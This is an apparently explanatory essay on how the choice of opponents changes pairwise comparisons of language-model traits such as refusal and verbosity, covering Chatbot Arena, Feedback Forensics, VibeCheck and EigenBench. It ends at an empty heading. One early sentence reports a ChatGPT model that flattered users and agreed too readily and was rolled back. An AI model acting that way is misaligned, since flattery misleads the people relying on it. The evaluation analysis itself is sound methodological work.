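# How the choice of opponents changes pairwise comparisons of language-model behaviour

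## How do paired answers become claims about a model's behaviour?

A pairwise comparison of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, records which of two models' answers to the same prompt has more of some quality. Evaluators began comparing models in pairs because much of what people care about in a reply has no answer key. A tester can check whether a model added up a column of figures correctly. Friendliness is much harder to rate on a fixed scale, but it is fairly easy to say which of two replies is friendlier.

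*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example in which several models correctly explained the acronym HTTP. A test of factual knowledge would give them all the same mark, but their replies differed in length and formatting. GPT-5.5 kept its reply short. The Claude and Mistral models used more bold type and emojis, and the Claude model wrote the longest reply.

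A trait is a feature that one answer can show more than another, such as length, flattery or refusal to answer. A model's behavioural profile is a list of its trait scores. Developers have practical reasons to want such profiles. For example, OpenAI had to roll back a ChatGPT model that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily, and it might have caught the problem earlier with better measurement.

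Every score in a profile built from pairs depends partly on a second model. A model that refuses one request in fifty looks cautious beside a model that never refuses and permissive beside one that refuses constantly, although its own behaviour is the same in both cases. How much this matters depends on how the pairs were formed and what the evaluator does with them.

### Battles, arenas and opponent pools

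In a battle, two models answer the same prompt and somebody compares their answers. An arena is a platform that collects battles on its users' own prompts and asks those users to vote for an answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. A visitor types any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers without naming the models. The visitor can vote for one answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they prefer one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

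Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, likens the procedure to a blind taste test. Voters define a good answer by choosing one, so nobody has to define it in advance. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The site is now called Arena, and according to Arena's *FAQ* it still counts only the votes that people cast while the models' names are hidden. Users can also choose the two models themselves in a separate mode, but those votes don't count towards the rankings.

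An arena does not compare every pair of models equally often. Chiang and colleagues gave more battles to pairs with similar performance because those pairs need the most votes to separate. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the current sampling policy, which allows extra battles for new and leading models and lets the company retire older ones. Each model therefore has its own opponent pool, meaning the models it is compared with and how often it is compared with each.

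### From votes to ratings

To turn votes into a ranking, an arena needs some way to allow for the fact that beating a strong model is worth more than beating a weak one. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each player a single score, written here as ξ, and derives every result from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

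Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning about 73 percent of battles, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to 0. They then find the scores that best fit all the recorded votes.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, estimate the same kind of score one battle at a time. After each battle, model A's rating moves from its old value to a new one:

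$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the result the two old ratings predicted, and K sets the size of the rating change. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. With K at 4, a win between two evenly rated models raises the winner's rating by two points and lowers the loser's by two, while a win that was nearly certain from the ratings barely changes either.

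The first Chatbot Arena leaderboard, published in May 2023, used Elo ratings (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Elo updates ratings after each battle, so recent battles count for more than old ones, and the same votes in reverse order can produce a different ranking. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. The site's operators switched to Bradley-Terry that December, citing more stable ratings and tighter margins of error (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

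Both formulas include the opponent's score as well as the model's own, so the rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents. This adjustment is only as good as the assumption that one number per model is enough to predict its results against every opponent.

### A vote for the better answer, a label for a trait

A vote in an arena records which answer the voter preferred, but not why. The voter may have liked the winning answer because it was correct or because it had headings and bullet points, and the data would look the same either way. To learn how a model behaves, an annotator, who can be a person or an AI model, has to compare the same two answers on a narrower question, such as which is longer or which refuses more.

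The resulting label implies neither approval nor disapproval. To investigate whether longer answers are better, evaluators can compare the labels with votes. Findeis and colleagues did this for 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. Where the annotator saw a difference in length, voters picked the longer answer about 58 percent of the time, a mild preference. Where one answer refused more than the other, voters picked the one that refused more only about one time in eight.

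A model's profile has to come from trait labels, because an arena rating is a poor guide to it. Voters reward many traits at once, most of them weakly, so models with quite different traits can get the same rating.

### How Feedback Forensics scores a trait

Feedback Forensics is an open-source toolkit for producing such profiles. The paper was first posted in September 2025 and has since been revised to cover newer models. The toolkit starts with a set of prompts, each with two answers that come either from an arena or from models the researchers have prompted themselves. It then adds two kinds of mark to every pair.

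The first identifies the model under study, called the target model. This takes no judgement, because a fixed rule looks up which model wrote each answer and selects the target's. If the target wrote neither answer, or both, the toolkit skips the pair.

An AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the experiments, assigns the second mark, the trait label. It receives the two answers in shuffled order as sample A and sample B, along with a list of rules such as "is more verbose" or "refuses to answer the question". For each rule it returns A, B, both or neither. It may return "neither" when a rule does not apply to the pair, and "both" in the rare case that the two answers share a yes-or-no trait. Otherwise it must choose A or B. One pass over a pair yields labels for many traits, which keeps the cost down. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of all the new annotations in the revised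 paper at slightly under 150 dollars.

The last step is to measure how closely the two sets of marks match. If the annotator keeps picking the target's answer as the wordier one, the target is wordier than its opponents. The score is calculated from three quantities.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. A trait that seldom comes up has low relevance, even if most of its labels favour one side.

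Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement that luck alone would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance, it reads

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Researchers normally estimate $p_e$ from how often each annotator uses each label, but Findeis and colleagues fix it at 0.5. In their model comparisons, the files always list the target model's answer first, so the mark for the target model always falls on the first position. The usual estimate counts this as an extreme bias towards first answers, which makes the expected agreement equal to the observed agreement. When they tried that estimate, kappa was zero or undefined for all 400 combinations of model and trait. Since the annotator sees the answers in random order, 0.5 is the right baseline, and it reduces kappa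 to $2p_o - 1$.

Strength, the toolkit's main score, is kappa times relevance. A little algebra makes it easier to read. Suppose that out of N pairs the annotator finds more of the trait in the target's answer W times and more of it in the opponent's answer L times. Then

$$\text{strength} = \underbrace{\frac{W - L}{W + L}}_{\kappa} \times \underbrace{\frac{W + L}{N}}_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{W - L}{N}$$

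Strength is therefore the share of battles in which the model shows the trait more, minus the share in which its opponent does. It runs from -1 to 1. If a model gives the wordier answer in 60 battles out of 100, its opponents do so in 30, and the annotator chooses neither in the other 10, then relevance is 0.9, kappa is one third and strength is 0.30.

Weighting by relevance shrinks the scores of rare traits. In the arena votes, where the toolkit compares trait labels with people's preferences instead of with a target model, kappa for refusal was -0.75, a strong aversion. But refusal was relevant in only 7 percent of pairs, so its strength was just -0.05. Findeis and colleagues defend the weighting with a case from the same data. Being more offensive applied in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons, but on kappa alone it would have ranked as the trait that voters encourage most. That seems a fair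 reason to prefer strength for a general overview. For a rare but serious behaviour, it would be better to look at kappa and relevance separately.

Strength also measures how consistently a difference appears, not how large it is. The annotator has to choose even when the difference is slight, so an answer five words longer counts as much as one five times as long. A model that always adds one sentence could therefore score as high on verbosity as one that always adds a page.

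To check the AI's labels, two of the authors labelled 101 arena pairs for ten traits without seeing its choices. Where both the combined human label and Gemini 2.5 Flash found a trait relevant, they picked the same answer 88 percent of the time on average. The two people agreed with each other at the same average rate. Agreement was 95 percent for verbosity but 64 percent for factual correctness, which is not far above guessing. This was a small check by people with a stake in the result. The pattern is still plausible, because an AI annotator can see which answer is longer but often cannot tell which one is true.

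### Ten models against GPT-4o

The toolkit's largest study of models covers ten chatbots from three companies: four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini models. The researchers took 500 English prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024 and filtered them by hand, partly to avoid offensive content. All ten models answered the prompts, as did GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o served as the reference model, meaning that the researchers paired every other model's answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. The annotator then labelled the pairs for 40 traits.

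The table gives strength for four of the traits. A positive number means that the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did.

| Model | More verbose | More bold and italics | Compliments the user's question | Refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.26 | -0.42 | -0.07 | -0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | -0.02 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.04 | 0.32 | -0.05 | 0.00 |
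| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | -0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.85 | -0.50 | -0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | -0.58 | -0.43 | 0.00 | -0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 | -0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 | -0.03 | -0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.03 | -0.01 |

The models differ widely in verbosity. GPT-5.1-Chat scores -0.85 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +0.74. If the annotator named a wordier answer in every pair, GPT-4o wrote more than GPT-5.1-Chat on about 92 percent of the prompts and less than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 87 percent. The margins of error are around five or six points, so the gap between the two models is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Differences of this size remained when a second AI annotator relabelled the pairs, although the choice of annotator considerably affected the results for some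 other traits.

Some changes within a model family are as striking as those between companies. Between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, verbosity fell from +0.23 to -0.85 and the use of bold and italics from +0.69 to -0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions far more than GPT-4o did, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not. Averaged over all 40 traits, the widest gap between two members of a family was 0.26 for the ChatGPT models and 0.13 for each of the other two families.

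The ten models' refusal scores hardly differ. All lie within about 0.02 of zero, which on 500 prompts means a difference of about ten answers at most. This is weak evidence that the models are equally willing to help, because strength can never exceed relevance, and ordinary prompts that researchers have cleared of offensive content give a model few occasions to refuse.

 

The researchers also dropped failed, refused and empty responses before labelling, which left 4,971 of the 5,000 possible pairs. The 29 missing pairs cannot change the overall results much, but if most of them came from one model, they would outweigh every refusal score in the table.

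A strength near zero can thus mean either that the model and its opponent show the trait about equally often or that the trait hardly ever comes up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's -0.04 on verbosity is probably the first case, since almost any two answers differ in length. The refusal scores look more like the second case.

Comparing scores across traits is also risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +0.74 on verbosity but only -0.45 on concision, although the two traits seem to be opposites. This is probably because the annotator skips pairs where it considers a trait irrelevant. In the general arena data, it marked verbosity as relevant in 96 percent of pairs and concision in only 47 percent.

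### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A second study used the method more narrowly, to compare two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the public version for download in April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, and users reported that the two behaved differently. The experimental version later became unavailable, but the arena's team had published some of its answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and labelled the resulting pairs of answers.

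The two versions differed almost completely on four traits. The arena version scored +0.97 on verbosity, +0.96 on bold and italics, +0.95 on enthusiasm and +0.92 on complimenting the user. It was less formal (-0.37), and the two versions barely differed on refusal (-0.02).

Pairwise scoring suits this question very well because people wanted to know how the two versions differed from each other, so no other opponent mattered. However, the resulting score can't be compared directly with scores from other pairings. The arena version's +0.97 is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.74, but this doesn't show which of them writes more, because the arena version was compared with the public Maverick and Gemini with GPT-4o, on different prompts.

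Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this in the first limitation they list, which is that all their measurements are relative to the underlying prompts and responses, and that the strength of a trait in a model is relative to the models used for comparison. In a table comparing their toolkit with alternatives, however, they describe strength as comparable across runs because it always lies on the same axis from -1 to 1. That claim needs qualifying, because zero on this axis means "no different from the opponents", so what it represents changes with the opponents even though the ends of the axis are fixed. Scores within the ten-model study do share a zero, because every model was compared with GPT-4o on the same prompts.

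The toolkit also accepts raw arena battles, where models are not guaranteed to face the same opponents. It scores each target model on whichever battles that model appeared in, so two models from the same dataset can have profiles based on different opponents. Strength, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, does not adjust for those differences.

### VibeCheck and EigenBench

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) builds relative scores differently, using AI models to find the traits as well as label them. In each run, GPT-4o reads a small sample of paired answers from two sides and proposes ways they differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly. Two cheaper AI judges then score each pair in a larger set 1, 0 or -1, depending on which side ranks higher on the scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as 0. The average over all pairs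 is the separability score. Like strength, it is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

The main experiment compared Meta's Llama-3-70b with a mixture of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on battles from Chatbot Arena. Llama's answers were scored as funnier, more heavily formatted, richer in examples and less likely to comment on ethics. Using scores of this kind, a simple classifier could identify which side had written an answer 80 percent of the time and predict the voters' choice 61 percent of the time.

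VibeCheck discards any trait whose separability falls below 0.05. This is sensible for finding differences, but it omits whatever the two models have in common. If both flattered their users equally, flattery would not appear among the traits. The list of traits also changes from run to run. When Findeis and colleagues ran VibeCheck on three models, each against GPT-4o, no trait name appeared in all three results. A reader who wants to compare several models therefore lacks a common zero point and a common set of traits.

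*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the models themselves as judges of one another instead of a separate annotator. The researchers write a "constitution", a short list of criteria for some value such as kindness, and collect a set of everyday questions. Two models answer a question without seeing the constitution. A third model reads the constitution and both answers, comments on each answer, and then picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. In an example from the project's conference slides, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 4 answered a question about how humans will become extinct, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged Grok's answer more compassionate.

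A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties turns these verdicts into a table of trust, in which the entry $T_{ij}$ expresses how far judge i favours model j's answers. Each model's final score is a weighted average of the trust it receives:

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}$$

Each model's judgements are weighted by its own score, so a model that the others rate as kind has more influence on the other models' kindness scores. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise of the method but concede that it may fail for some values. For example, a plain-spoken model may not be a good judge of plain speaking. For display, they convert the scores to an Elo-like scale on which a model with the average share of trust gets 1500. These scores are meaningful only within the group of models that produced them.

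They also tested how changing the group of models affects the scores. They started with four models, added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both, and rescaled the results so that the original four could be compared. Most scores moved by ten points or less, which they describe as relatively stable. The exception was Grok 4, which fell from 1501 to 1478 when both Claude models joined. GPT 4.1 rose from 1482 to 1487, so Grok 4 went from 19 points ahead of it to 9 points behind. Gaps this small could be noise. Even if the change is real, the added models served as both opponents and judges, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

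## Why does a model's score change when its opponents change?

Strength subtracts the opponent's wins on a trait from the model's own, so the opponent's behaviour directly affects the score. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, we can calculate the exact size of this effect with a few lines of algebra. The effect is harder to calculate for traits that come in degrees, such as length.

### Traits that are present or absent

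A model that refuses a task almost always refuses all of it. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate an environment in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, and only 24 of them included a partial answer.

Suppose that model i refuses a share $q_i$ of the prompts and model j refuses a share $q_j$ of the same prompts. The annotator makes no mistakes and calls a tie when both models refuse or neither does. Write b for the share of prompts that both refuse. Model i then refuses alone on a share $q_i - b$, and model j refuses alone on a share $q_j - b$, so

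$$\text{strength of } i \text{ against } j = (q_i - b) - (q_j - b) = q_i - q_j$$

The overlap b cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the two models refuse the same prompts or different ones. Suppose one model refuses 100 prompts out of 1,000, another refuses 20, and 15 prompts are refused by both. The annotator then finds 85 prompts that only the first model refuses and 5 that only the second refuses, a difference of 80 in 1,000, or 0.08. With no overlap, the counts would be 100 and 20, and the difference would still be 80.

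Some annotator errors are harmless. If an annotator misses one in ten lone refusals, regardless of which model wrote them, every model's strength shrinks by a tenth and their order does not change. An annotator that recognised blunt refusals but missed polite deflections would be worse, because a model's score would then depend on how politely it refuses as well as how often.

Against several opponents, a model's strength is the average of its strengths against each of them, weighted by how often it meets them. With $w_{ij}$ for the share of model i's battles that are against model j,

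$$s_i = q_i - \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j$$

The sum is the average refusal rate of the opponents. A model's score is its own refusal rate minus that average.

Suppose four hypothetical models, A, B, C and D, refuse 10, 4, 2 and 20 percent of prompts respectively. The table gives the scores of A and B against three possible opponent pools.

| Model | Only C as opponent | Only D as opponent | Half C, half D |
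|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses 10%) | +0.08 | -0.10 | -0.01 |
| B (refuses 4%) | +0.02 | -0.16 | -0.07 |

Within each column, A scores 0.06 higher than B, which is the true difference between their refusal rates. But comparing scores across columns can be misleading. If A meets only D and B meets only C, A scores -0.10 and B scores +0.02. Anyone who reads these scores as a profile will conclude that B is the more cautious model, although A refuses two and a half times as often. More data won't help, because the annotator labelled every battle correctly and the scores have no sampling error.

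Less lopsided pools can also reverse the order of two models. This happens when the model that refuses more often also faces opponents that refuse more often, and the opponents' average refusal rates differ by more than the models' own rates do. For A and B, the opponents' averages must differ by more than six percentage points. If C and D are the only opponents, A's share of battles against D has to exceed B's by more than about 33 percentage points. For example, if A meets D in 60 percent of its battles and B meets D in 20 percent, A scores about -0.03 and B about -0.02.

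### When the order survives

When two models face the same mix of opponents on the same prompts, the pool's average is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

$$s_A - s_B = q_A - q_B$$

A change in the common pool then moves every score by the same amount. The zero point shifts, but the order of the models and the gaps between their scores stay the same.

The opponent and the prompts both matter, because two models compared with the same opponent can still be ranked in the wrong order if the prompts differ. Suppose half of all prompts are everyday questions and half are sensitive ones. A refuses 2 percent of the everyday prompts and 18 percent of the sensitive ones, B refuses none and 8 percent, and C refuses none and 4 percent, so their overall rates are still 10, 4 and 2 percent. If A is compared with C only on everyday prompts, it scores +0.02. If B is compared with C only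 on sensitive prompts, it scores +0.04. B then scores higher than A, although A refuses more often overall.

This problem especially affects refusal. In the three collections of human votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, refusal was relevant in 5 percent of pairs from MultiPref, 7 percent from Chatbot Arena and 16 percent from PRISM, whose conversations focus on controversial and value-laden topics. Verbosity was relevant in 94 to 96 percent of pairs in all three. The collections also contain different models, so topics may not explain the whole difference. The link to the prompts is more direct in *GlobeBench*, where all but 22 of the 3,696 refusals occurred because a request triggered restrictions on cyber content. A test without such requests would have made the same models look almost equally willing to help.

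Leaving refused items out of the calculation would give two of the refusing models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, pass rates of about 45 and 44 percent. *GlobeBench* warns against comparing these figures with other models' scores because they depend on which items each model answered.

A common pool raises a practical difficulty, because a model normally doesn't play against itself. In a round robin, where each of n models meets every other model equally often, each one has a slightly different set of opponents. Fortunately this does no harm. Writing $\bar q$ for the average refusal rate of all n models,

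$$s_i = q_i - \frac{n\bar q - q_i}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(q_i - \bar q)$$

Every score is the model's distance above or below the overall average, multiplied by the same factor. In the four-model example, the average is 9 percent and the factor is 4/3, which puts the models in the correct order, with D at +0.147, A at +0.013, B at -0.067 and C at -0.093.

The result also applies to traits other than refusal. A model playing against itself would score zero on any trait, because neither side has an advantage, so including self-matches would only shrink all the scores by the same proportion. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard of 27 models, also leaves out self-matches when it measures overall preference. It estimates how many points each model would earn in a round robin against the other 26, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Leaving out self-matches there stretches the scores by a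 factor of 27/26, or about 4 percent.

This argument requires every opponent to come up equally often. Suppose instead that opponents are drawn with fixed weights, 50 percent for B, 30 percent for D and 10 percent each for A and C, except that no model can draw itself. C then meets the mild model B in five battles out of nine. B can't meet itself, so it meets D in 60 percent of its battles. C's opponents refuse 10 percent of prompts on average, and B's refuse 14.4 percent. C scores -0.080 and B scores -0.104, so C appears to refuse more than B although it refuses half as often. The weights were the same for both models, so their opponents differed only because of the rule against self-play.

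The zero point of a round robin depends on which models take part, even when the design is perfectly balanced. *GlobeBench* illustrates this, although it scored models one at a time and not in pairs. It tested 20 models, and all the refusals came from four Claude models. Usable answers and refusals total 32,550, or a little over 1,600 per model if every model received the same items. On that assumption, the four models refused between about 40 and 80 percent of the items. If the 20 models had played a round robin on refusal, each of the 16 that never refused would have scored about -0.12. Without the four Claude models, all 16 would have scored 0. An evaluator who compared the two results might think the 16 models had become more cautious, even though their behaviour was identical.

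### Why kappa behaves differently

Kappa, the part of strength that ignores ties, doesn't shift so neatly. It divides the difference between lone refusals by their total:

$$\kappa = \frac{q_i - q_j}{q_i + q_j - 2b}$$

The overlap b no longer appears in the numerator, but it remains in the denominator. Kappa therefore depends on whether the two models refuse the same prompts, as well as on their refusal rates.

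If refusals are independent, meaning that one model's refusal doesn't change the probability that the other refuses, then A refuses alone in 9.8 percent of its battles with C, and C refuses alone in 1.8 percent. That gives A a kappa of +0.69. Against D, A refuses alone in 8 percent of battles and D refuses alone in 18 percent, so A's kappa is -0.38. If instead the stricter model in each pair refuses everything the more lenient one refuses and some other prompts as well, A's kappa is +1 against C and -1 against D. A's strength is +0.08 against C and -0.10 against D under both assumptions.

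Kappa can rank two models in the opposite order from their refusal rates, even when both face the same opponent. Suppose A's refusals are independent of C's, while B refuses every prompt that C refuses, plus another 2 percent. C never refuses a prompt that B answers, so B gets a kappa of +1, while A gets only +0.69 even though it refuses more often. Against an opponent that never refuses, every model that refuses at least one prompt gets a kappa of +1, regardless of how many it refuses.

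This complicates the use of kappa for rare but serious behaviours. Kappa measures only which side of a pair shows the behaviour more consistently. To compare how often two models show it, the evaluator has to multiply kappa by the relevance.

### Traits that come in degrees

Most of the 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues measured, such as length and formality, come in degrees. Strength depends only on which answer has more of the trait, not on how much more. For these traits, it is therefore not a difference between two rates, and changing the opponent can do more than shift every model's score by the same amount.

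One consequence is saturation. Imagine that each model has a typical level of verbosity on some scale and that its answers vary around that level along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a model's typical level is d units above its opponent's, its strength is

$$\text{strength} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The square root of 2 appears because both models' answers vary. The following table shows two hypothetical models, one at level 2 and the other at level 3, against three opponents.

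| Opponent's level | Model at level 2 | Model at level 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.84 | +0.97 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | -0.28 | +0.28 | 0.55 |
| 5 | -0.97 | -0.84 | 0.12 |

The two models are one unit apart, and the more verbose one scores higher against every opponent. But the gap between their scores is more than four times as large against the middle opponent as against the opponent at level 0. Both models nearly always write more than the opponent at level 0, so their scores against it can differ only slightly. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from noise. If each model answers its own random sample of prompts, an evaluator needs about four times as many prompts to separate them with the same confidence against the opponent at level 0 as against the middle one.

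Real comparisons of answer quality show strong saturation. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, with AI models as judges. They ranked the models from all pairs, then tried to recover this ranking from comparisons with only one of the 22 at a time. On about 500 of the prompts, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat all the others. Comparisons with o3 on those prompts are therefore of little use for ranking the other models.

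With o3 as the common opponent, two models received different verdicts in 45 percent of cases. The highest share for any opponent was 61 percent, with o3 Mini. The figure for o3 would be even lower if the judges hadn't separated clear losses from slight ones. Trait labels in Feedback Forensics don't make this distinction, so a prompt on which the opponent always shows more of a trait adds the same -1 to every model's total.

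Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how well each single-opponent ranking matched the ranking from all pairs, using a rank correlation (1 means perfect agreement). With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.82 when the opponent was o3 and 0.83 when it was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, but 0.96 when it was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Opponents that produced more distinct verdicts generally also produced better rankings, as we would expect from saturation. The judges assessed overall quality, not individual traits, but the same arithmetic applies to any comparison in which one side nearly always wins.

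Saturation also makes the scores a poor basis for deciding which trait changed most between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. Findeis and colleagues found seven traits, including friendliness, engagement with the user and the use of personal pronouns, on which the arena version scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumption, the step from 0.92 to 0.97 represents about as large a difference in the trait as a step from 0 to 0.33. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real answers needn't follow a bell curve.

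### The same opponent can produce either order

In the bell-curve example, a bad choice of opponent narrowed the gap between the models' scores but kept their order. A bad choice can also change the order. X and Y are two more invented models. X always writes 300 words, while Y writes 100 words 60 percent of the time and 1,000 words the other 40 percent, regardless of the prompt.

| Opponent | X | Y |
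|---|---|---|
| Always writes 200 words | +1.0 | -0.2 |
| Always writes 500 words | -1.0 | -0.2 |

X looks far more verbose than Y against the 200-word opponent and far less verbose against the 500-word opponent. Both models faced the same opponent each time, so using a common pool doesn't keep their ranking the same here. If the pool contains both opponents, X scores higher when fewer than 60 percent of the battles are against the 500-word model, and Y scores higher when more than 60 percent are.

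Neither order of X and Y is right for every purpose. Y writes more on average, 460 words to X's 300, but X writes the longer answer in 60 percent of direct comparisons and gets a strength of +0.2. The average is more useful to someone who pays for output by the word. A user who wants to know which model will probably give the longer reply to the next question should look at the direct comparison.

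These four models have a consistent order in direct comparisons. The 500-word model beats X, X beats the 200-word model, the 200-word model beats Y, and the remaining pairs fit the same order. The reversal therefore doesn't require a cycle, in which each model beats the next and the last beats the first. It happens because strength depends on how many of a model's answers are longer than the opponent's and how many are shorter. All of X's answers are between 200 and 500 words long, so X wins every comparison with the 200-word model and loses every comparison with the 500-word model. None of Y's answers are in that range, so its results are the same against both.

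The value of each possible answer depends on the pool of opponents. When comparing length, the value of a 300-word answer is the share of opposing answers that are shorter minus the share that are longer. A model's strength is the average value of its answers. Changing the pool changes how far apart these values are. If most opponents write between 200 and 500 words, differences within that range change an answer's value a lot, but going from 600 to 1,000 words hardly changes it.

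This also explains why comparisons of refusal are so much more stable when the opponents change. A model either refuses a prompt or answers it normally. If the pool refuses a share p of prompts, a refusal is worth 1 - p and a normal answer is worth -p. A new pool can raise or lower both values, but they always differ by exactly 1.

Some comparisons of graded traits are also safe. If one model is at least as likely as another to exceed any given length, it will score at least as high against any pool of opponents they share. The condition should hold on each prompt separately, because a prompt that calls for a long answer will usually lengthen the opponent's answer too. The bell-curve models meet the condition because they differ only in their typical level. X and Y don't, because X exceeds 200 words more often than Y but exceeds 500 words less often. Whether real models meet the condition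 has to be checked in the data.

### The same effect in medical statistics

This problem also arises in rank tests, which compare groups of patients by the order of their measurements rather than their values. *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018) examines a standard score for each group, the probability that a random patient in the group has a higher measurement than a random patient from the whole sample, with ties counted as half. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives strength. The whole sample corresponds to the opponent pool, and each group is weighted by its number of patients.

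One simulation used four groups drawn from bell curves with averages of 10, 9, 9 and 8 and the same spread. With 25 members in each group, the top group scored 0.36 above one of the middle groups, and the other middle group scored 0.36 above the bottom one. The gaps were equal, as expected, because both true differences are one unit. When groups of 10, 20, 20 and 50 members were drawn from the same curves, the gap at the top fell to 0.25 and the gap at the bottom rose to 0.41. Half the sample now came from the bottom group, so differences near the bottom of the scale counted for more.

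A researcher could easily mistake the unequal gaps for evidence that a treatment works better in one subgroup than in another. The standard rank test showed no sign of such a difference with equal groups (p = 0.95) but apparently strong evidence of one with unequal groups (p = 0.0065). An analysis based on averages found no difference in either case.

Changing the opponents can also change the ranking. Brunner and colleagues used specially numbered dice to construct three groups that beat one another in a circle. With equal group sizes, all three scored 0.5. They then changed each group's share of the sample but kept the numbers on the dice the same. The third group scored highest when the shares were two thirds, one twelfth and one quarter, and lowest when they were one quarter, two thirds and one twelfth.

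They recommend giving every group equal weight, whatever its size. In the simulation with unequal groups, this brought the two gaps back to 0.35 and 0.33, roughly within sampling noise. The score then no longer depends on how many patients a researcher recruited for each group. Similarly, an evaluator of language models could average a model's strengths against each opponent instead of pooling all its battles.

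Equal weighting stops the frequency of battles from affecting the score, but the evaluator still has to choose which opponents to include. Against one 200-word opponent and one 500-word opponent, weighted equally, X scores 0 and Y scores -0.2. If the evaluator adds a second model that always writes 500 words, X falls to -0.33, below Y, which stays at -0.2.

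## Which opponents does a model meet in an arena?

In an arena, some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Chatbot Arena's selection weights (each pair's share of all battles) have been uneven since its first week in 2023. The team first matched models it expected to be close in quality, then switched to random pairs, and added another model near the end of the week. According to Arena, these changes left the models with unequal numbers of battles among the first 4,700 votes.

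### How Arena chooses the pairs

To concentrate votes on close matches, whose results vary the most, Chiang and colleagues devised a sampling rule. With n for the number of battles a pair has had and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the estimated variance of its results, the chance of drawing that pair next is

$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n+1}}$$

The right-hand side measures how much one more battle would shrink the pair's margin of error. If two pairs have the same variance, the rule draws one with 100 battles about eight times as often as one with 400.

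By 2025 the site also had a loosely commercial reason for uneven sampling. Its visitors wanted frequent access to the best models and early access to new ones, so LMArena, as the company was then called, showed both more often (LMArena, 2025). The extra battles also helped new models reach a stable rating sooner.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. In the version of 30 April 2026, Arena gave new and leading models as examples of models it sampled more heavily. The current version omits these examples, but we can't tell from the omission whether the practice has changed.

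Some opponents never appear on the leaderboard, because developers can test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena guarantees only that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20 percent of battles are between public models, so up to 80 percent could include an unreleased one.

Matching by rating can distort a behavioural profile if highly rated models share habits. For example, if they tend to write longer answers, models mostly meet opponents about as wordy as themselves, so wordy and terse models both look closer to average than they are. The same pattern reversed the order of models A and B in the earlier refusal example.

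The pool also changes quickly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026. Even if Arena drew every pair at random from the models active on the day of each comparison, a model added in October would face different opponents from one removed in August.

### What reweighting can correct

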